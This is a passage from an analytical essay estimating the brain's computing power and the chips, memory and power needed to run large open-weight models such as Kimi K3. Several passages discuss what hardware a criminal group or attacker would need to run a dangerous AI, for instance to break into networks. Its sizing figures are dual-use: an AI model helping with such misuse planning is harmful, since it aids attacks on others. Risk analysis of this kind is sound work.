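AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), assuming 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses that each pass on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers. The median machine managed 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per edge. At that ratio, a supercomputer that matched the brain's TEPS would have 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

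The weak point is the ratio of 530, which describes how engineers balanced those eight machines. AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio. At 1 FLOP per edge, the same traffic would give only 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate also uses the same inputs as the count of spikes and synapses, so agreement between the two adds little evidence for either. Carlsmith mentions this kind of estimate but has not vetted it.

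### Copying the brain in detail

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a brain's internal workings, as opposed to a program that only does the same tasks. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for building one. As AI Impacts reports, they gave these figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

- A spiking network, which models when each neuron fires, takes 10^18 FLOP/s.
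- Electrophysiology, which adds the electrical currents in different parts of each neuron, takes 10^22 FLOP/s.
- The metabolome, which adds the chemicals of the cell's metabolism, takes 10^25 FLOP/s.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) updated the calculation for two scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, slowly lose voltage, and fire when the voltage reaches a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

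The rough figures for each species come from the report and the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The last column divides these figures by the capacity of a Rubin GPU, which has 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Species | Neurons | Speed and memory | Rubin GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | within one modern GPU | 1 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | within one modern GPU | 1 |
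| Mouse | about 70 million | 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 1 to 2 terabytes | 2 or 3 for speed, 4 to 7 for memory |
| Human | about 86 billion | 10^19 FLOP/s, 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | 2,500 for speed, 3,500 to 10,400 for memory |

In theory, a cluster of 40,000 Rubin GPUs could emulate a human brain at this level of detail. The criminal group's 500 gaming cards would have about 1% of the necessary speed.

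The human figure could be too high or too low. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons says that a digital neuron usually needs 1 million to 10 million operations per second. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives about 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, at most a tenth of the website's figure. His numbers may suit small brains better, since a fruit fly's neurons have an average of only about 360 synapses each.

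As in Carlsmith's estimate, the total depends heavily on how idle synapses are handled. These emulations typically update them every 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the total by a few orders of magnitude. A 100- to 1,000-fold reduction would bring 10^19 down to between 10^16 and 10^17, within Carlsmith's range. However, most software can't yet work this way, and keeping track of the spikes could offset some of the reduction in a dense, busy network.

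In the other direction, both scenarios leave out glia, slow chemical signals and long-term changes in synapses. A brain copied this way could not form new memories. More detailed models might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

Brain simulations have needed a lot of hardware. Researchers in Japan simulated a human-sized cerebellum on the K supercomputer, which could do 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Running it in real time at the same efficiency would take about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Lu and colleagues simulated a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, and it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Schons attributes that slowdown to slow connections between the GPUs.

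Neither model was a copy of anyone's brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better brain emulations is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Method | Result, in FLOP/s unless stated | What the number means |
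|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Computation that is plausibly enough to do what the brain does |
| Retina, from Moravec's robot vision | 10^12 to 10^15 | Cost of the brain's tasks, if they cost as much as edge and motion detection for tissue of the same size |
| Retina, from deep networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | Cost of predicting the spikes of individual cells |
| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Cost of the brain's tasks, given two guesses |
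| Landauer limit | 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second | The most information that 20 watts could erase |
| Traffic between neurons | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | Speed of a supercomputer with as much traffic as the brain |
| Emulation, 2025 figure | about 10^19 | Cost of running simplified copies of all the neurons and synapses |
| Emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Cost of copying the brain at three levels of detail |

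The results run from 10^12 to 10^25, a spread of 13 orders of magnitude. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about the brain itself. But Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures for the same brain span seven orders of magnitude because they differ in how much of its physics and chemistry the computer has to reproduce.

Sharma explains the narrower range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the same way. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding dendrites, then glia and slower chemical signals, raises the total.

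Someone who sets the requirement for a dangerous AI at 10^25 FLOP/s is using the computing power needed to simulate the brain's chemistry. That many operations per second is more than 1,000 times the number of bits a 20-watt brain could erase in a second. To pass the scientist test, an AI has to produce good science, which it can do without tracking the chemicals in a scientist's neurons.

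## Deciding whether the brain estimate is a minimum or an upper bound

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain what a brain estimate can prove. Someone who wants to bridge a river wonders whether they have enough bricks, and the only example they can study is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, and the minimum is 100,000 or fewer. The builder can't tell from the count how many fewer, because a more efficient design may be possible. If the old bridge is made of steel, the builder first has to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. The result is less certain, but it is still an estimate of how many bricks would be enough.

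If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain does, then any mental task a human can do requires at most 10^15 FLOP/s. That is an upper bound on the requirement, but the argument's first premise depends on a lower bound, a level below which no machine can do the task.

This upper bound assumes the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. A bad program might need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Byrnes thinks that if his own low estimate is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, make up for it with scale, and still not find it years later. The high requirement would then be due to the software available at the time, and a better program could remove it.

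To turn a brain estimate into a minimum, someone has to show that no machine could manage with less computation than the brain.

### The energy equation

Stiefel and Coggan try to show this, and theirs is the most detailed published case for a barrier. They estimate the power needed by an AI well beyond human intelligence by multiplying four numbers:

Power needed = power of one brain × relative inefficiency of computers × number of humans to beat × margin

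They use these values:

- A human brain runs on 12 watts.
- A computer needs 2.7 × 10^13 times as much energy as a brain for the same computation.
- The AI has to beat 8 × 10^9 people together or, in a version they call much more optimistic, just one.
- It has to beat them by a factor of 3.

The two versions give:

12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 watts

12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 watts

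Power stations in the United States had a capacity of about 1.2 × 10^12 watts in February 2022. An AI would need about 800 times the US capacity to beat one person and 6.5 trillion times the US capacity, or about 2% of the Sun's total output, to beat everyone. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that with any reasonable inputs, the power required is orders of magnitude beyond a large industrial country's capacity, and they invite readers to try other values.

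### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

The factor of 2.7 × 10^13 does most of the work in both versions. It comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain that included details of its molecules, cells and circuits. That is a demanding choice within a range that, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, runs from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on the detail. The calculation has four steps:

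1. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s of computing capacity and 270 kilowatts.
2. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, 10,000 times as many, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the brain's 12 watts should give the relative inefficiency. The paper puts it at 9 × 10^8.
4. The simulation needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity, so it ran about 3 × 10^4 times too slowly. Multiplying 9 × 10^8 by 3 × 10^4 gives 2.7 × 10^13.

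Step 3 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10^8, a quarter of the stated figure. The paper's estimate that one second of simulated human thought would take 7.7 × 10^13 joules confirms this. A real brain uses 12 joules in that time, so the ratio is about 6 × 10^12, again roughly a quarter of 2.7 × 10^13.

Correcting the error lowers the power needed to beat one person from 9.7 × 10^14 to about 2.4 × 10^14 watts. That is still 200 times US capacity, so the conclusion doesn't change.

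Simulating biology in detail matters far more. Running the simulation for a whole human brain in real time would take 1.46 × 10^15 × 10,000 × 3 × 10^4, or about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. That is about 440 million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough.

### Running the equation again

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the power a computer needs to match one brain. A reader who prefers an estimate of the brain's computing speed can instead use the power a current chip needs to reach that speed.

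About 700 watts is a fair round figure for the power needed to run 10^15 FLOP/s. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and reaches about that speed. A Rubin GPU, including its share of the data centre's power, uses 625 watts per 10^15 FLOP/s, and Colossus 2 uses about 630. These figures are for peak speed, so real work would take more power, perhaps two or three times as much.

With 10^15 FLOP/s for each brain, the equation gives:

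700 watts × 1 × 3 = 2.1 kilowatts to beat one person threefold

700 watts × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 1.7 × 10^13 watts, or 17 terawatts, to beat everyone threefold

The first result is roughly the power an electric kettle uses, and the second is 14 times US capacity. The table shows the same calculation for other brain estimates.

| Computation assumed for one brain | To beat one person threefold | To beat eight billion people threefold |
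|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain detail, as published | 9.7 × 10^14 watts | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| Blue Brain detail, slip corrected | 2.4 × 10^14 watts | 1.9 × 10^24 watts |
| 10^21 FLOP/s on current chips | 2.1 gigawatts | 1.7 × 10^19 watts |
| 10^17 FLOP/s on current chips | 210 kilowatts | 1.7 × 10^15 watts |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on current chips | 2.1 kilowatts | 17 terawatts |
| 10^13 FLOP/s on current chips | 21 watts | 0.17 terawatts |

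The conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that an AI must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of the brain. Without that assumption, every figure in the middle column is within reach. Even 10^21 FLOP/s would take a little over twice the power of Colossus 2, and Carlsmith puts the chance that this figure is too low at less than 10%. The other is that the AI must outperform all of humanity at once. If it must, only the lowest brain estimate in the table keeps the requirement below US capacity.

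The published power figure for beating one person is about 460 billion times the 2.1 kilowatts from the re-run calculation. The slip accounts for a factor of 4. Better chips account for a factor of about 260, since the Blue Brain computer used 185 kilowatts for every 10^15 FLOP/s. Part of that gain probably comes from the less precise numbers that AI chips use. The remaining factor of 440 million comes from biological detail.

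Stiefel and Coggan allow that leaving out some of the detail might improve efficiency by a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. That is true for their larger figure, but not for their estimate of the power needed to beat one person. Dividing that estimate, 9.7 × 10^14 watts, by 1,000 gives 9.7 × 10^11 watts, which is already less than US capacity. Correcting the slip as well lowers it to about a fifth of US capacity.

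Multiplying by eight billion is a separate problem because it treats the output of brains as additive, though the paper acknowledges that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. Much of what eight billion brains do is also repetition. Each one keeps its own body upright, recognises faces and learns a language from scratch, and an AI competing with humanity wouldn't have to do any of that eight billion times.

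The margin of 3 comes from comparing human and chimpanzee brains, and it assumes that brain size measures ability. That assumption is doubtful. According to figures collected by the machine-learning engineer Jacob Cannell in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, while a human has about 20 billion.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

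Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that an AI needn't copy a brain's structure. They agree, but maintain that it must still do the same amount of computation as the brain. They compare this to pulling a cart. A car is very different from an ox, but moving the cart a given distance takes the same work whichever pulls it.

They rule out clever programming as a way around this because they consider clever algorithms "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable". They also don't accept success in limited areas, such as solving a maze or producing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. In their view, a machine has to match the highest human abilities, including the ability to act independently and adapt.

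The comparison with a cart assumes the point in dispute, that thinking takes a fixed amount of computation regardless of the method. Physicists can measure the work of moving a cart without knowing what pulls it, but nobody has a similar measure for thinking. Even in simple arithmetic, the amount of computation depends on the method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, while multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer, 500,500, in two operations.

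Original science may still have no such shortcut, and any machine able to do it may need roughly a brain's worth of computation. Stiefel and Coggan assume this and offer no measurement to support it. Even if they are right about the highest human abilities, the claim about dangerous AI concerns particular tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, which an AI could do whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

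Coggan and several new co-authors have since repeated the equation's result in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) and applied it to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. They argue that energy requirements alone make the progress it describes through a superintelligence named Agent-4 "very likely physically impossible" with current chip designs.

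They don't give a new estimate of the inefficiency factor, and their benchmark is still the Blue Brain Project, which has since closed. But they explain more fully how much simpler artificial neurons are than real ones.

That difference might mean that today's AI lacks something important. But it also means that a network of artificial neurons needs far less computation than a Blue Brain simulation with the same number of cells. Agent-4 is a fictional descendant of today's AI models, which use these simpler artificial neurons, so the equation estimates the energy needed by a different kind of machine from Agent-4.

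### Why the brain's energy use says little about AI

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. A brain needs about 10 watts. He calculated that if computers' energy efficiency doubled every three years, it would take about 120 years to match the brain's.

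Sandberg (2016), who had co-written the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, replied to Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He wasn't sure which brain estimate Krauss had used, so he inferred it from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. The world's computers used an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most brain estimates.

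The 10-terawatt requirement was based on an average that included many old and inefficient machines. A good graphics card of the time used about 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which would have cut the requirement to 16 gigawatts. On current AI chips, 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 280 megawatts, less than a third of the power of Colossus 2. Sandberg remarks that assuming a speed for the brain and then calculating an energy requirement "will give you any answer you want".

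His main objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the brain's speed, is that the energy a task takes depends on the level at which a system carries it out. A computer can sort a list of 1,000 items in microseconds because it works on the items directly. A person takes about an hour because they have to read, compare and move the items one by one, and each of those steps involves a huge number of neurons.

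Stiefel and Coggan put the brain's power use at 12 watts and a laptop processor's at 150 watts. At those rates, a brain uses about 43,000 joules to sort the list in an hour, and a laptop processor uses 0.0015 joules to sort it in 10 microseconds. By this test, the laptop is about 30 million times as efficient. Stiefel and Coggan find the brain more efficient because they measure a computer imitating a brain, and a person sorting a list is closer to the reverse. Neither ratio necessarily holds for research or hacking.

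Sandberg also points out that some useful calculations are awkward for brains. Artificial networks often learn by methods that use information from across the whole network. A computer can carry out these methods directly, but a neuron can respond only to the signals that reach it, so brains may do something similar indirectly.

He then looked for a true minimum. As a network of neurons runs, small uncertainties about its state grow, and information about its earlier state is lost. In one simple model, the network loses about 1 bit each time a neuron fires, or 10^11 bits per second for 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second. Erasing bits at that rate at the Landauer limit would take about 10^-10 watts, some 11 orders of magnitude less than a brain uses.

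Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it applies only to a machine that mimics the brain's activity neuron by neuron. An AI that worked another way might lose more or less information. This is the only attempt here to derive a minimum from physics, and the figure is far too small to stop anyone from running a dangerous AI. Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy use is "merely a proof of existence". It shows that a system this efficient is possible, but others might do the same tasks with much less energy.

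### A simulated calculator and a game of chess

Byrnes uses a pocket calculator to show how simulation inflates computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the calculator's chip doing the multiplication, tracking how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more computation.

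A program called DICE uses something like the second method to run early video games, simulating them transistor by transistor. In 2011, even the fastest PC couldn't run its simulation of *Pong*, a game from 1972, at normal speed.

Engineers can easily write a program that does a calculator chip's arithmetic without simulating the chip, because they know what it computes, but nobody understands the brain well enough to do the same for it. This makes the software harder to find, but it doesn't raise the minimum amount of computing needed. Training can also produce a program that does a task directly, even though nobody could have written it by hand.

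Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests why a brain might use enormous computing power and still do some tasks badly. It imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the game's blocks. It performs only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. Human brains may be similarly inefficient at chess, since they evolved for very different activities. If so, a high brain estimate could be correct and still be a poor guide to how much computation chess needs.

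Chess is also the best-measured example. Byrnes found Christiano's comparison with an insect's brain plausible because he thinks a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But this compares sizes rather than computation, and a chess program may run its network thousands of times before each move.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) provides better evidence, using a chess program without a neural network. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down versions of it and older programs, limiting how many positions each could examine. He converted those limits into the speeds of old computers.

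Stockfish 8 played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion until 2000, when limited to about 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 desktop PC with a 486 chip could do 70 million. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. With later software, a home computer sold three years earlier could have matched him. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), estimates that Stockfish on an ordinary 1997 PC would have a rating of about 3,000 on the standard Elo scale, compared with about 2,850 for Kasparov.

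This supports Christiano's comparison. If each of a bee's billion synapses receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the rate Carlsmith assumes for human synapses, together they receive 10^8 to 10^9 spikes per second. Kasparov-level chess takes fewer instructions per second than that, and about 14 million times fewer than the 10^15 operations per second estimated for the human brain.

The experiment has limits. Hippke kept the memory constant, although old machines had much less of it. He also expects diminishing returns, because any program can do only so much on a very slow computer, and he suspects that better software will never reduce the hardware needed for chess by more than three orders of magnitude. Chess also has fixed rules and a small board. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though he couldn't say how much better. He thought an intelligence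 no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science, might outdo humans at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested a much lower requirement. He said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually get human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them hundreds of years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982.

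Byrnes knows of no written argument for either guess, and he reports an objection to the second. A machine that sees has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of its video. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames per second has 9.2 million pixels per second. Three operations on each pixel would take 28 million operations per second, but even the fastest 286 chips ran at only about 25 million cycles per second. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he doubts is enough to hold what a person knows.

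The pixel objection is weaker against the 1995 computer, which was several times faster, and an AI doing mathematics or writing software might not need video at all. The memory objection still applies, since home computers that year typically had 8 or 16 megabytes, so Yudkowsky's guesses are still unconfirmed. But a critic of the energy argument doesn't need them, because one modern gaming card does about three million times as many operations per second as the 1994 PC.

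### If brains are close to the physical limits

Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as physics allows for a computer of its size and power. If nothing could be more efficient than the brain, the brain estimate might be close to a minimum after all.

Cannell starts by saying that the usual Landauer limit is too low to be a fair comparison. A switch that spent so little energy would make mistakes half the time or take forever. A reliable one needs up to about 1 electronvolt, a unit of energy used for single particles, which is around 50 times as much. He then estimates the energy for two things the brain has to do:

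- Signals have to travel along its wiring. A reliable signal takes about 10^-13 joules per bit for each millimetre, which is also roughly what the wires in computer chips use. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt.
- Synapses have to combine signals. If a synapse in effect multiplies two numbers with 8-bit precision, it needs about 100,000 electric charges to keep the noise down, at 0.1 electronvolts each. That is 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

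Yudkowsky claimed that the brain falls short of the thermodynamic limit by a factor of about half a million, because neurons pump thousands of ions to reset themselves after each spike. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replied that this compares a synapse to a simple on-off switch, although a synapse does the work of a multiplier. He puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, so the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits.

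His result depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. He acknowledges that most synapses are less precise and could need far less energy, though he thinks the precise ones account for most of the total. Other writers soon disputed his physics, and one reader offered $250 to have it checked.

Even if Cannell is right about the physics, his calculation covers the energy used per operation, not how many operations a task needs. He says his analysis leaves out the efficiency of the brain's software, and he limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He thinks there is quite a strong case that brains are inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. A brain could therefore waste almost no energy on each operation and still use millions of times more operations than chess requires.

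Efficiency also depends on what one is trying to save. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds and AI to planes. A bird may use fewer calories per mile, but a plane flies faster and carries more. Another reader objected that an AI could use a brain the size of a factory. A human brain has to fit in a skull and run on food, whereas a data centre can draw a billion watts.

Cannell still considers AI dangerous, but his conclusions would mainly affect how quickly it could improve. If brains are near the limit of energy efficiency, an AI that redesigned its own hardware would have little room for sudden gains, and the best designs would resemble brains.

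Cannell also doesn't think energy rules it out. He estimates that 1,000 GPUs from 2021 could run about 1,000 brain-sized AIs on at most 1 kilowatt each. He thinks the world could power billions of them without a dramatic increase in electricity production. That is optimistic, since two billion would need up to 2 terawatts. His figure for one AI is close to the 700 watts in the re-run equation, whereas Stiefel and Coggan's inputs give 3.2 × 10^14 watts for matching one person. The estimates differ because Cannell assumes a network as large as the brain, while Stiefel and Coggan assume a simulation of its biology. Their views on the brain's efficiency can't explain the difference, since both sides consider it highly efficient.

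Even if 10^15 FLOP/s were a true minimum, the criminal group's 500 gaming cards would be fast enough. They might not have enough memory, because Cannell's figures of 2 × 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each come to 125 terabytes, about eight times what the group has. A company with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would have about 90 times the memory it needed.

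## Calculating what an existing AI model needs to run

Estimating an AI model's computing needs takes far less guesswork than estimating a brain's. Developers of open-weight models publish the size and layout of their networks, so anyone can calculate the computing power needed to run one.

### Two FLOP per active parameter

To produce a token, a language model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers. Each number that comes out of a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers that went in, and the weights are the model's parameters. The chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, so each parameter takes 2 FLOP. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters and takes about 12 FLOP.

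Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in almost every layer and uses 16 of them per token. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion are active for each token (*Kimi K3*).

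Only the active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Take a model with 40 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second, much faster than anyone talks:

1. 2 × 40 billion = 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token
2. 8 × 10^10 × 50 = 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is 1/250 of one estimate for the human brain (10^15 FLOP/s) and about 2% of the peak speed of an RTX 5090. Based on FLOP/s alone, this gaming card could run about 50 copies of the model, but in practice it may not be able to run even one.

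### Memory

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters in total. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 terabytes of memory. Developers often round them to 4 bits, which reduces this to 500 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would need 16 cards.

The 40 billion active parameters take only 20 gigabytes and would fit on one card, but the other experts have to be loaded too. The router may pick different experts for the next token, and Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, explains that the router can't pick one that isn't loaded. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, lists a requirement of about 640 gigabytes at 4 bits.

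A user could leave the experts on a solid-state drive and load each one when the router selects it. A fast drive reads roughly 10 gigabytes per second, so loading the 20 gigabytes needed for each token would take 2 seconds. The model would write about 43,000 tokens a day. That is too slow for a chatbot, but someone with one task and plenty of time might accept it.

### Bandwidth

Even when the parameters are in a chip's memory, the processor has to fetch the active ones again for every token. The same example needs:

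1. 40 billion active parameters × 0.5 bytes = 20 gigabytes per token
2. 20 gigabytes × 50 tokens per second = 1 terabyte per second

One terabyte per second is the full bandwidth of an RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes used for his estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gives its speed as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the model would use all of the card's bandwidth and about 5% of its arithmetic. (The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so this assumes that the experts somehow fit.)

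The 5% doesn't depend on the size of the model. At 4 bits, each byte fetched holds two parameters, which take 4 FLOP to process, while the card can do 83 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch a byte. A Rubin GPU can do about 208, so it would be idle more of the time.

### Sharing the cost between users

A chip can avoid some of this waste by working for several users at once. It fetches a weight, uses it for one token in each user's conversation, then fetches the next. If every user's token needed the same weights, an RTX 4090 could serve about 20 users before its arithmetic speed became the limit.

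With a mixture of experts, sharing helps less when there are few tokens, because different tokens need different experts. If Kimi K3's router chose at random, ten tokens would use about 148 of the 896 experts in a layer, so the chip would fetch about nine times as much expert data as for one token. With 1,000 tokens, nearly every expert would be used, and each would process 18 tokens on average. This is one reason to run such models on a large scale. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

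Sharing makes the model slower for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured this on the B300, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from the generation before Rubin. A chip processed 2,027 tokens per second in total when each user received 200 per second, and 7,855 when each user received 30. These totals include the tokens the model reads and writes. Reading needs less bandwidth per token, because the model can process many tokens of a prompt together.

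A company with millions of customers therefore gets far more output from each chip than someone running one conversation. But an attacker can get much of the same benefit by running many copies of the model on different parts of a job, because the copies can share one set of parameters.

### Long texts

A model would waste a great deal of work if it processed the whole text again for each new token. It therefore keeps some numbers for every token it has already read, and these take up memory too. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers each store about 512 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, a text of a million tokens takes:

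24 × 512 × 2 bytes × 1 million = about 25 gigabytes

The other 69 layers keep a fixed-size summary, however long the text is. Without such techniques, the total would be far higher. But users with different texts can't share this memory, so ten users with a million tokens each would together need 250 gigabytes.

The 2-FLOP rule is also safe only for short texts, because it leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which involves no parameters. Based on Kimi K3's published layout, comparing a new token with one earlier token takes roughly 5 million FLOP. At about 44,000 tokens, these comparisons take as much arithmetic as the active parameters, and at a million tokens they take over 20 times as much. Writing 50 tokens per second at that length would require about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a quarter of the 10^15 brain estimate.

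### Two open-weight models from 2026

The French company Mistral's Large 4 model has a trillion parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 52 billion of them are active, and that a compressed version runs on four B200 or four B300 GPUs. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave 49 billion for the preview, a difference too small to matter here. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so four have 768 gigabytes, which is enough for a 4-bit version, at 500 gigabytes, but not for an 8-bit version.

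Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large. At 4 bits per parameter, it should take 1,400 gigabytes, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes because Moonshot stores some parameters at higher precision. That is slightly more than the 1,536 gigabytes of memory on eight B200s. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, lists 16 B200s, eight B300s or 32 of the older H100s.

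The power figures in the table assume Rubin GPUs, which have as much memory as B300s, at about 2,500 watts each.

| | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 1 trillion, 52 billion | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion |
| Arithmetic at 50 tokens per second, short text | 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Memory for the parameters | about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits | 1,561 gigabytes |
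| Data-centre chips | 4 B200s or B300s | 8 B300s, 16 B200s or 32 H100s |
| Power, on as many Rubin GPUs as B300s | 10 kilowatts | 20 kilowatts |
| RTX 5090 cards with enough memory for the parameters | 16 | 49 |

Twenty kilowatts is 1,000 times what a brain uses. Byrnes considered that ratio in a reply to a comment on his post. He calculated that the electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and he thought people would barely notice.

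vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives measured speeds. On 16 GB300s, a version of the B300 that comes paired with an ordinary processor, Kimi K3 wrote 118 tokens per second for a single user. By the 2-FLOP rule this takes 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the chips can do.

Bandwidth explains only part of the gap. Moonshot stores the 896 experts at 4 bits but keeps the parameters that every token uses at 16 bits. The 16 experts chosen in each layer have about 49 billion parameters in total, which take up 25 gigabytes, and the other 55 billion active parameters take up 110 gigabytes. Fetching these 135 gigabytes 118 times a second uses 16 terabytes per second, about an eighth of the chips' combined bandwidth. The chips spend much of the remaining time passing results to each other and starting each small step of the calculation. vLLM's engineers made the model 6% faster by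 shortening one preparatory step from 870 microseconds to 34.

They gained much more from speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so it fetches its parameters once for several tokens. This raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The method works best on predictable text. The large model accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per pass for code and 2.6 for creative writing.

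One copy of Kimi K3 would fit on 49 gaming cards, so the criminal group's 500 cards could hold ten copies. The 49 cards would cost about $98,000. Data moves between gaming cards much more slowly than between data-centre chips, so each copy would probably run well below the speeds that vLLM measured.

### One gaming card or a hundred

Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would probably fit on one gaming graphics card, while Cannell thinks it would need many. They agree that about 10^14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, but disagree about memory and bandwidth.

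In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020:

1. He guesses that GPT-3 could be squeezed into 100 gigabytes and would still contain 100 times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any person has. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take about 1 gigabyte.
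2. About 10% of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

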